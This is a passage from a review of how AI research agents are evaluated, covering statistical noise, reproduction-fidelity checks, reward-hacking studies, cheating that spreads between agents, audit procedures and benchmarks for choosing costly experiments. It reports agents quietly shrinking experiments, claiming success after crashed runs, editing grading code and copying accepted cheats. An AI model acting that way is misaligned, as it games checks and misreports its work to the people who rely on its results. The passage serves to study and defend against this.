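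Unreliable scores also seem to explain why AIRA2 stopped improving on long runs until Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed its evaluation. The fixed version set aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final submission. Submissions chosen with the 10% that guided the search kept improving on the test data as the run went on, whereas overfitting should have made them worse. Some noise remained, since oracle selection was still about four points better. The team warns that real overfitting could appear as agents get more computing power.

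The same inflation affects leaderboards, where the reader picks the top agent. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and found the winner on each draw. They measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, and scaled the average excess down because the full set is larger. They estimated that the top score of 79.2%, shared by two entries, was inflated by 0.9 points. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

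To check the method, the team picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction can't account for developers tuning their agents to a public benchmark.

### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

The method for calculating an interval depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the tasks in the benchmark, the evaluator should resample runs within tasks, as Brilliantov and colleagues do:

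1. For each task, draw as many runs as it has, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Average the drawn runs within each task, then average across tasks.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the claim is about tasks of this kind in general, the evaluator should resample whole tasks at random, keeping each task's runs together. Ninety runs on 30 tasks are not 90 independent results, because runs on the same task tend to have similar results. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small for a general claim. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this. Resampling tasks also assumes that the benchmark is a fair sample of the tasks the claim covers, which no formula can check.

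To compare two agents, the evaluator subtracts one agent's average from the other's on each task, averages the differences, and calculates an interval for that average by the same resampling. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant. Checking whether the agents' separate intervals overlap can miss a significant difference. On 29 MLE-bench competitions, Malena averaged the 69.3rd percentile (66.7 to 71.8), and a chain of shorter sessions, each building on the last, averaged the 64.7th (62.0 to 67.4). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the 4.6-point difference was 1.0 to 8.4, which excludes zero.

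Comparing agents task by task helps most when the claim is about tasks in general, because a hard task lowers both agents' scores and its difficulty largely cancels out in the difference between them. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the evaluator ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

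The report has to name the method used to calculate a "±", because the symbol can mean very different things. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list a medal rate of 57.8% ± 5.2 for AIRA2 and 78.9% ± 1.1 for a rival called CobraAgent. The 5.2 matches the standard error for 90 independent attempts that each succeed or fail. The same formula would give CobraAgent ± 4.3. The 1.1 probably comes from comparing CobraAgent's overall medal rate across three repetitions, so it leaves out the variation between tasks. CobraAgent's result looks almost five times as precise as AIRA2's, mostly because of the difference in formulas.

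Testing many pairs of agents also produces false winners. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* applies standard corrections to all the pairs, so an evaluator can't test 45 and report only the two with significant differences.

### When only a few runs are affordable

An evaluator who can afford 20 runs has to choose between more tasks and more repeats. Let *D* be the variance between tasks in the agent's expected score, and *P* the variance between runs on the same task. With *N* tasks and *k* runs on each, the standard error for a claim about tasks in general is

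$$\sqrt{\frac{D + P/k}{N}}$$

For example, if *D* is 0.15 and *P* is 0.10, one run on each of 20 tasks gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, while four runs on each of five tasks give 19 points. For the same number of runs, adding new tasks reduces this error at least as much as repeating old ones. Repeats are better when the claim is about a few particular tasks, or when the evaluator has run out of suitable tasks.

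Some repeats are still necessary to measure the noise. Resampling within tasks fails completely with one run per task, because every draw is identical and the interval has no width. With three runs it makes the standard error about 18% too small. A better method for very small numbers is to combine the noise from several tasks. If an agent runs twice on each of ten tasks and *d* is the difference between its two scores on a task, the standard deviation of a single run is about

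$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum d^2}{20}}$$

This estimate assumes similar noise on every task. Wiedmann and colleagues found that higher-scoring configurations varied less, so the estimate may be too low for the hardest tasks.

A significance test on only a few runs may be unable to reach significance, whatever the results. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term records of people, points out that five paired runs can't reach *p* < 0.05 on the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results. Even if one method wins all five, the *p*-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. Six wins out of six would give 0.031.

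Evaluators can reduce some of the noise without more agent runs by using a larger hidden test set, which usually costs little. Where training costs little compared with the agent's session, they can also rerun the submitted code with several random seeds to see how much of the variation comes from training. They should publish every individual score, since a reader can judge three points on a plot more easily than an interval calculated from them. It also helps to report differences as counts of runs. In *MLE-World*, with three runs on each of 17 tasks, one run changes the gold-medal rate by 2.0 points, so the 9.8-point lead mentioned earlier amounts to five runs out of 51.

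Evaluators have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until one agent is significantly ahead, they will eventually get that result even when the two agents are identical.

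## Checking that the reported experiment was the one carried out

Fidelity is the degree to which the experiment that ran matches the one specified or reported. Rerunning a program shows how much its score varies, but not whether it carries out the experiment the agent describes. For example, if the code trains on a tenth of the required data, ten runs can produce similar scores without testing the reported experiment.

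A program can finish without an error and still run the wrong experiment, as did the CodeScientist program that chose its agent's actions at random. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a faithful reproduction, and a script can finish normally without meeting any of them. The code must contain the paper's method. The data, training and baselines must stay relevant to the original experiment. The experiment must be able to test the paper's claim at the scale the budget allows, and its results must be valid evidence for or against that claim.

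Outsiders often lack the records they would need to check which experiment was run. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of research-agent systems release their code, but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces, which record what the program did as it ran.

### Thirty reproductions and five kinds of failure

Yu and colleagues built ABE-Ralph, a harness that combines a coding agent with automatic checks. Before the agent starts, a file called a contract lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines and expected results, the parts of the method the code must contain, and the budget. In the published example, the agent can use a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory for at most 18 hours. The agent then works through eight steps, including finding the real dataset, trying the program on five to ten samples, running the main experiment and writing a report.

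The team ran ABE-Ralph once on each of 30 well-known machine-learning papers from 12 areas. The harness got 93% of the experiments to run, but only 13 of the 30 passed every check. The other 17 had 33 failures between them, of five kinds:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method replaced, or main comparison missing | 5 | The agent never ran the slower image generator that the paper's method was meant to beat |
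| Protocol changed without notice | 6 | After a download failed, the agent trained a summarisation model from scratch instead of using the pretrained one |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | With little data, a shallower image-segmentation network beat the full one |
| Results saved under the wrong name | 2 | The agent wrote "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |
| Experiment incomplete | 16 | The agent produced no results for an object detector on a standard dataset |

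These failures vary in seriousness. A wrong file label is a software fault, and a small experiment can reverse a paper's conclusion even if the agent reports everything accurately. Four of the 17 runs were only incomplete, and a fifth was incomplete and had a naming fault. The other 12, or 40% of all runs, had a replaced method, a changed protocol or a reversed conclusion.

The clearest mismatch between report and experiment came from a paper on reinforcement learning. All nine runs on simulated walking and running robots crashed. The agent still reported success at this kind of continuous control, based on the much simpler task of balancing a pole.

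The 57% failure rate comes from only 30 runs, so its 95% interval is wide, at about 39% to 73%. A larger budget would probably lower the failure rate. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the main text uses a document-search experiment to illustrate the naming fault, but the appendix lists the same experiment as clean.

### How memory and time limits change an experiment

Suppose an agent has to train an image model on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, and the graphics card runs out of memory. The agent can get the program running by shrinking every picture to 64 × 64, which leaves one-sixteenth of the pixels and, in many networks, cuts the memory needed to process them by a similar factor. The program then finishes and prints a plausible accuracy, but that accuracy measures how well the method works on small pictures without fine detail. If the report doesn't mention the change,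 readers will take the result for a test of the original method.

Yu and colleagues use this example to show what ABE-Ralph should forbid. They also report that Claude Code, given the same requirements without ABE-Ralph's checks, often lowered the resolution or bypassed parts of a network to get a program to finish.

A permitted fix keeps the pictures at full size and processes fewer of them at a time. Training normally takes a batch of pictures, calculates from each one how the network should change (its gradient, *g*), and applies the average. If the batch has 32 pictures, the agent can process four groups of eight and update the network only after the fourth group. The update is the same, because

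$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} g_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group } j} g_i\right)$$

| | Specified | Shrunken pictures | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 256 × 256 | 64 × 64 | 256 × 256 |
| Pictures per update | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Pictures in memory at once | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Pixels in memory at once | 2,097,152 | 131,072 | 524,288 |

Even this fix can change some experiments. The equation holds only if each picture's gradient doesn't depend on the other pictures in its group. SimCLR, one of the 30 methods, learns by comparing pictures within a batch, so smaller groups give it fewer comparisons. The agent should report this change too. If the full-size pictures still don't fit, it can stop and explain why, or run the smaller experiment and say that it is smaller.

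Time limits push agents to use less data and training. In the run on the Vision Transformer, an image classifier designed for pretraining on a very large dataset, the agent skipped the pretraining and trained on a small dataset. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and an older type of network outperformed it, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The result may be sound for small datasets, but it doesn't test the paper's claim.

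Grading rules can reward an agent for shrinking an experiment without saying so. This happens when an incomplete experiment scores zero but a smaller one with a plausible number scores full marks. Evaluators can reduce this incentive by giving partial credit for a smaller experiment that the agent reports honestly, and by checking beforehand that the full experiment fits the budget.

### Weaknesses of the automatic checks

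ABE-Ralph has one check each for numbers, logic and code structure. As Yu and colleagues define it, the number check compares the agent's result *m* and its baseline *b* with the published values *m*\* and *b*\*. It requires

$$\operatorname{sign}(m-b)=\operatorname{sign}(m^*-b^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|m-m^*|}{|m^*|}\le\epsilon$$

If the published score is 0.78 and the tolerance ε is 5%, an agent that gets 0.75 passes, as long as its method still beats the baseline.

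The algorithm in the paper's appendix is much cruder. It only looks for an entry for the method under each dataset in the results file, so an absurd value would pass. The check affects the final verdict only by turning a full success into a partial one when the results file is missing.

For the logic check, an LLM reads the paper's claims and the agent's report and decides whether the experiment met those claims. The version in the appendix doesn't give the LLM the code, so it can't detect a change of resolution that the report leaves out. The LLM is Claude, the same model that carried out the experiment.

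The structure check should compare the pattern of function calls in the agent's program with that of the original method, but the version in the appendix searches the main program file for the names of required components. A component that the program contains but never uses could pass, and a correct one in another file could fail.

Another program assigns the failure types by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "upper bound". This search can flag an agent that reports training from scratch but may miss one that does so without reporting it, which is a serious flaw in a system meant to find unreported changes.

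Some of the 13 clean runs may therefore contain unnoticed changes, and some of the failures may be false alarms. Yu and colleagues report no comparison between their checks and expert readings, as PaperBench does for its judge. They did test each check by deleting its instructions from the agent's prompt. The average score fell most without the logic check, from 44.2 to 38.7. This test shows how much the instructions helped the agent, but not how many faults each check catches.

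*Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why such checks need testing on real failures. The team wrote checks for scientific programs, such as whether a solution satisfies its equation. The checks accepted correct programs in all 28 tests and caught all seven planted faults, but they flagged only one of seven programs that had actually failed a benchmark. Planted faults tend to be ones that whoever wrote the check already had in mind. The team kept the final grading separate, so an agent got no credit just for passing the checks.

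### How often agents cheat on research tasks

An agent that shrinks an experiment may just be trying to finish it. Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting a higher score without doing the intended task, usually by exploiting a flaw in the grading or the data. The term comes from training, where a model learns from rewards. An agent gets no reward during an evaluation, but it may repeat habits that earned rewards in training.

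Reward hacking seems to be much more common in research tasks than in general software tasks. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. The behavior was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks of RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and it occurred in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have reward hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, but those tasks were also harder and used a different harness.

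The problem has persisted in newer models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. That figure leaves out unsuccessful runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for o3.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. Each of its three data-modelling tasks contains a flaw that an agent can use to raise its score on the public test data, but the gain disappears on hidden data. Seven agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each attempted 180 task instances. LLM judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%.

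Some of that conduct may be poor statistics rather than deliberate cheating, since half the prompts only asked for a high score. But a separate LLM judge found signs in most of the hacked runs that the agent had recognised the problem. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the average hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment made no difference. METR had found that instructions not to cheat barely affected o3.

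The gap between public and hidden scores was a much better guide to which runs were hacked. In the classification task, the median gap was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be hacked and half a point for the others. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so the gap does not independently confirm their verdicts, but it is large enough to be a useful warning sign.

In an older design, the agent could edit the grading program. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, found that agents tried to alter the grading in half of their runs but never tried to train on the test data. The agents used small models, and any edit to the grading program counted as an attempt, so some edits may have been mistakes. The result is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows how easily such a design can produce false scores.

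### Cheating that spreads between agents

Research agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests what happens when one of them cheats. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and used programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade working around the test, but agents could report the fault.

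Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

The agents often copied a teammate's cheating. After seeing a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

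Agents probably copy an accepted cheat both because its acceptance makes it look permitted and because it shows them a solution that works. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance label affects copying, but most agents still copied the cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

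These rates don't predict how often cheating spreads in ordinary research, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments also used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more probably depends on the setting.

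The spread of cheating also complicates the statistics, because runs that share notes or code are not independent and the usual confidence intervals will be too narrow. Starting each run with a new agent and no shared record avoids this. Carrying over notes alone may do little harm. On a second problem, 39% of new agents cheated when given notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% when the notes came from an agent that hadn't. Within a single conversation, the rates were 70% and 32%. When an evaluation tests teamwork, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

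### Preventing false results, and the cost in realism

Each protection also removes something that real researchers can do:

| Protection | What it prevents | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden grading data | Fitting the submission to the answers | The agent can't study its errors on those data or find wrong labels |
| Separate grader | Changes to how the score is calculated | Researchers usually write and correct their own evaluation code |
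| Clean workspace for each run | Use of answers left by earlier runs | Researchers build on old notes and failed attempts |
| Controlled network access | Looking up the solution or downloading a finished model | Researchers read new papers and install software as they need it |
| Record of changes to the protocol | Unreported changes to the experiment | Exploratory work slows down, and the agent may behave better because it knows about the record |

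Evaluators need to use a separate grader and also block access to the test data. In Atinafu and Cohen's tests with scripted attacks, each protection alone left the other's target exposed, and only the two together stopped every attack. A separate grader increased the median running time by 25% to 31% with real agents, though the full protection added only about 2% when the agent made no changes. Time limits that include grading should allow for this delay.

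Evaluators can easily restore some of the lost realism. They can give the agent its own validation data to study and its own evaluation code to improve, as long as neither determines the final score. They can supply a fixed collection of papers and software in place of the open internet, or allow more network access and look for violations afterwards. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used auditing agents that read a project's recorded history to detect forbidden downloads.

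A record of changes should show the old setting, the new one, the reason, the time, and whether the agent had already seen a result. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) offers a model for this, a harness that logs every hypothesis and lets the agent add entries but not delete them. In one case, the agent first gave a hypothesis a 35% chance of being true, lowered this to 16% after a test, and marked it as refuted. All three steps remain in the log.

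Such a log doesn't show that the tests were demanding. In these experiments, the agent eventually supported every hypothesis that it had initially given more than a 70% chance of being true. It may have judged those hypotheses well, or its tests may have been too easy to pass. An agent can also forget or omit an entry, so the harness should save every change to the files automatically.

### An audit procedure

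Protections can fail, and they don't prevent honest mistakes, so evaluators also need to audit finished runs.

1. Before the first run, list the components that must not change, such as the dataset and its size, the picture resolution, the essential parts of the method, the baselines, the length of training and the metric. List separately the changes that the agent may make if it reports them. The audit instructions in *rTaste* (2026) offer a sensible rule for anything not on either list. They tolerate a departure that the experiment needed in order to run at all, or one that probably didn't affect the result. A departure that plausibly changed the result, or the question, makes the experiment unfaithful. A negative result is not a fault.

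2. Compare the report with the code and the logs. For each important number, find the run that produced it and check the settings that were in force. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes a number that no run ever produced from a real number that the agent reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A search for the number in the logs will expose an invented one, but a misattributed one will turn up there and look genuine. The auditor shouldn't know which model did the work.

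3. Rerun the main result on a fresh machine, with new random seeds and more data. More data can show whether an effect was luck or existed only at small scale. A rerun of the same code will repeat any error in the method, however, so the most important results also need a new implementation. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) does this by having several programs written independently for the same idea and comparing them with the one originally selected.

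4. Have experts read a sample of runs. They should read every run that the automatic checks flag, every surprisingly high score, and a random selection of the rest. METR's experience shows why the random selection matters. It compared two ways of finding reward hacking in the same set of runs, and each missed cases that the other found.

5. Publish the share of runs that failed the audit, by type of failure, along with the number that nobody could audit.

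The random selection also lets evaluators estimate the share of all runs that failed. Suppose the checks flag 40 of 200 runs, and experts confirm 28 of those as failures. The experts also read 32 of the 160 unflagged runs and find four failures, or 12.5%. At that rate, about 20 of the 160 unflagged runs probably failed, which brings the total to 48, or 24% of all runs. Counting only the confirmed flags would give 14%. Because the experts read so few unflagged runs, the true share could be from about 18% to 36%.

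Runs that fail the audit because of the agent's conduct should stay in the average and count as unsuccessful. If an agent appears to succeed in 70 of 100 runs and the audit rejects 20 of those successes, its success rate is 50%. Removing the 20 runs would raise the rate to 62.5% and reward the agent for cheating on tasks it couldn't do.

Many runs can be impossible to audit. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories made by research agents and found that 79 lacked a dataset or trained model needed for the audit, 10 had no source code and 3 had no report. Its figures for inconsistent results therefore apply only to the repositories it could audit, which may be better or worse than the others. Evaluators can prevent most of these gaps by having the harness save the data, code, trained models and logs before it shuts down the sandbox.

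## Testing how agents choose slow, costly or irreversible experiments

Most of the benchmarks covered so far can't show whether an agent would choose slow, costly or irreversible experiments well. A poor experiment on a computer usually wastes only minutes or hours, and an evaluator who doubts the result can rerun the program on a fresh machine. A greenhouse trial takes half a year, occupies space that other trials need, and yields one noisy harvest figure. Nobody can go back to the planting date and try another temperature.

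### Why the budget becomes a number of experiments

Making many quick attempts works when checking each one takes little time or money. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved bounds on decades-old problems, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 2,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success, but eight attempts will do so only 8% of the time. *SimulCost* (2026) argues that in physics simulations, measures that count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds become impractical when every attempt costs money.

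A token limit is also nearly meaningless here. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), where agents run a simulated greenhouse, the model calls for two versions of a year cost between 5 and 8 cents. Experiments are the scarce resource, so the evaluator should limit those. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) does this with a program that stands in for the laboratory. The agent orders measurements in fixed batches, such as four rounds of 48 chemical reactions, and the program records each order in a ledger that the agent can't edit.

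Some physical experiments are still cheap enough to run in the thousands. Scientific American reports that an AI-driven system ran more than 36,000 tests of different reaction mixtures in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. Evaluators also tend to choose fast experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* gives a cycle of one to two days as one reason for testing models on Gibson assembly, a method of joining pieces of DNA. Success on such tasks is weak evidence of how agents would handle experiments that take months.

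### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is the usual numerical method for choosing experiments when only a few can be run. It treats the experiment as a black box, which *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes as something whose inputs we can vary and whose outcomes we can observe without knowing the formula that connects them. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untried setting, the model predicts the outcome and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is usually larger for settings further from those already tried.

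A common rule then picks the setting *x* with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far:

$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f(x) - f_{\text{best}},\, 0)\right]$$

Suppose the best greenhouse setting so far earned €30 per square metre. The model predicts €31 for one new setting, with a standard deviation of €1, and €29 for another, with a standard deviation of €6. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected improvements are €1.08 and €1.93. The method selects the second setting despite its lower prediction, because that setting could turn out much better.

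*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found that language models such as Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than this method at choosing genes and molecules to test, and barely responded to the results they received. That may no longer hold. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) cites a later study of gene experiments in which shuffling the results removed the agent's gain, so the agent must have been using the results.

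### SlowLab's year in four greenhouse compartments

In SlowLab, the agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for 365 days. For each crop, it fixes six settings, including day and night temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of lamp light. A crop takes 180 days plus two days of cleaning, so the agent can grow at most eight full crops across the four compartments. Stopping a crop early destroys it and earns nothing. The crop variety and the building differ between sites, and the agent has to learn about them from its own trials.

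At the end, the agent recommends one set of settings. A private evaluator simulates it for January and July plantings in three years of weather the agent never saw. The score is the average profit margin per square metre.

Ding and Feng preregistered the comparison, fixing the sample size, prompts, code and main tests before the run. They tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash on 48 new sites, twice per site. The baseline was a version of Bayesian optimisation that starts from a standard grower's setting.

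| Method | Margin before experiments (€/m²) | Margin after the year | Gain | Gap to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 | 4.28 | |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 1.27 | 3.99 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 2.05 | 4.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 2.65 | 5.60 |

After a year of experiments, the models had only about matched the standard setting, which a grower could have used without running any experiments. All three models' gaps to the baseline are well above €2, which Ding and Feng had set as the smallest difference that matters. But the models did not receive the standard setting, and their worse starting points account for about a quarter of GLM's gap, half of MiMo's and 70% of DeepSeek's, while the rest of each gap comes from the search.

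One DeepSeek campaign shows how a search can fail. The agent grew two crops with its initial settings, which earned €22.45 and €20.49. After they finished, it tried one crop with much more light and heat, which lost €15.58, and one with much less, which earned €8.79. It then recommended its initial settings, having used only four of the eight possible crops. Both new trials were too far from the original settings to show whether a small change would help.

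### Mid-season measurements

Every campaign had two versions with the same first plantings. In one, the agent could read measurements such as temperature and cumulative harvest while crops grew. In the other, it saw only the totals of finished crops. Access to the measurements did not improve any method's result. The differences were all slightly negative, but small enough to be due to chance.

The models planted the greenhouse in two batches. In 94% to 100% of the campaigns with measurements, depending on the model, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, although they could have filled empty compartments in mid-season. Ding and Feng conclude that the readings never changed what the models planted. The schedule alone doesn't quite prove this, since an agent could still use old readings when planting its second batch. Waiting also may not have hurt the models' results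 much. The baseline planted in mid-season, using a tool that predicts a crop's final margin from its readings, and it gained nothing from the readings either.

Ding and Feng also tested whether the models had good evidence but misread it. They gave the records of 64 campaigns to each model and to the baseline's selection step, and had each make a new recommendation. None did significantly better than the original recommendations. Even the baseline's selection step gained at most €1.67 on average from any one model's records, much less than the gaps in the table. The models' main weaknesses were therefore probably their starting points and choice of experiments.

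### How far the SlowLab result reaches

The baseline's lead depends on the knowledge built into it. Ding and Feng first tried plain Bayesian optimisation, which scored €7.30 below the standard setting in a pilot. They replaced it with a version that starts from that setting and uses patterns learned from 788 simulated crops on other sites. They later found that their software had passed the settings to the baseline in the wrong order. Fixing this raised the baseline's score from €31.10 to €33.62 and more than doubled two of the three gaps.

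The choice of models limits the result even more. All three were cheap, DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, and GLM's reasoning was capped at 1,024 tokens. On Wen and Liu's experiment-planning tasks, the same GLM model passed 2 of 18 trials, while GPT-6 Astra passed 13. SlowLab's scores are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest agents would manage the greenhouse.

### Lucky readings and uncontrolled experiments

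When measurements are noisy, an agent must choose between trying something new and repeating a promising experiment. Karim and Keon built a simulated laboratory, Wellocate, to measure how agents make this choice. The agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Each reading differs from the true value by about 7%. One version uses an artificial set of values, and another uses real measurements of the protein GB1 under scrambled names. In both, the best candidate has a value of 8.76.

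| | Repeats, artificial | Final choice, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The fixed rule tries small changes to its best candidate and repeats that candidate a set number of times per round. Karim and Keon chose that number after seeing which worked best on each set of values, so the comparison somewhat favours the rule. Even so, two of the models searched far too narrowly on GB1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 distinct candidates per campaign and DeepSeek V3.1 measured 2.4. When they received a list of ten untried candidates each round, their final choices improved by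 more than three units. They had been repeating measurements largely because they ran out of new candidates to try. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements. With the artificial values, its final choice rested on a single reading in 78% of campaigns.

An agent can also buy plenty of data and still learn little. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on finding which variables directly affect an outcome, using observations and more expensive experiments. In the simpler of two settings, a budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78%. Yet even with the largest budget, only 15% of attempts included a properly controlled experiment, one that isolates a variable's direct effect.

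Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors they could classify in that setting to experimental design and few to interpretation. This result is partly due to their method, which assigns each error to the earliest step that failed. They also report that agents often already had enough observational data to find the answer with the right calculation, so better analysis could have made up for poor design in some campaigns.

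### ARIA's worlds with hidden rules

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, tested whether agents can discover rules that no textbook contains. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has three to six simulated instruments and about five rules that differ from those on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they stay out of training data.

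The agent, called Albert, divides the work among several LLM roles. One proposes hypotheses, another picks one to test, and a third runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Two models then count the correct rules, and people check many of the results. The score uses the best of three runs in each world.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Agents can therefore discover some unfamiliar rules by experiment, but the scores probably overstate their reliability. The scores come from the best of three runs, and a typical run would find fewer rules. False rules are also not penalized, so a theory with three true rules and two invented ones scores the same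 as one with only the three true rules.

In early runs, some agents could see logs from previous attempts and tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence to a scientist. But it meant the runs were no longer independent, so the researchers isolated each run and restricted its memory.

In a second ARIA test, the agent has to find a good mixture of 40 compounds from noisy measurements, and every experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. When agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. The better choice for a laboratory depends on how much its experiments cost, so the evaluator should report material quality and the number of experiments separately, as well as the combined score.

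### Decisions from real laboratory records

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, has 20 tasks built from real drug-discovery and genomics records. Each task stops at a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agent receives the records up to that point and has to commit to a next step. A rubric of 20 to 22 criteria, based on what the laboratory decided, determines the score.

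GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, each with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 49%. The other three agents met between 18% and 30%. Each agent attempted each task once. The agents were better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but 21% of those that required a choice or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

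Reilly and colleagues then chose five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task for GPT-6 Astra, which got all five right. In one task, a compound strongly activated a signalling pathway in dying cells, and nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents had designed the right test but ranked it second. The added sentence told GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something that only occurs alongside the effect, and its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

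Gamow Labs concludes that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The test is good evidence that the records contained enough information to get these five decisions right. It is weaker evidence about the models' judgement, because people who knew the answer wrote the hints, and working out which consideration matters is much of the skill. Each hint was also tested only once. Repeating the tasks with an irrelevant extra sentence would help show how much the hints' content mattered. The company offers to produce more tasks of this kind for partners, so it has a commercial interest in finding a weakness that such tasks could help fix.

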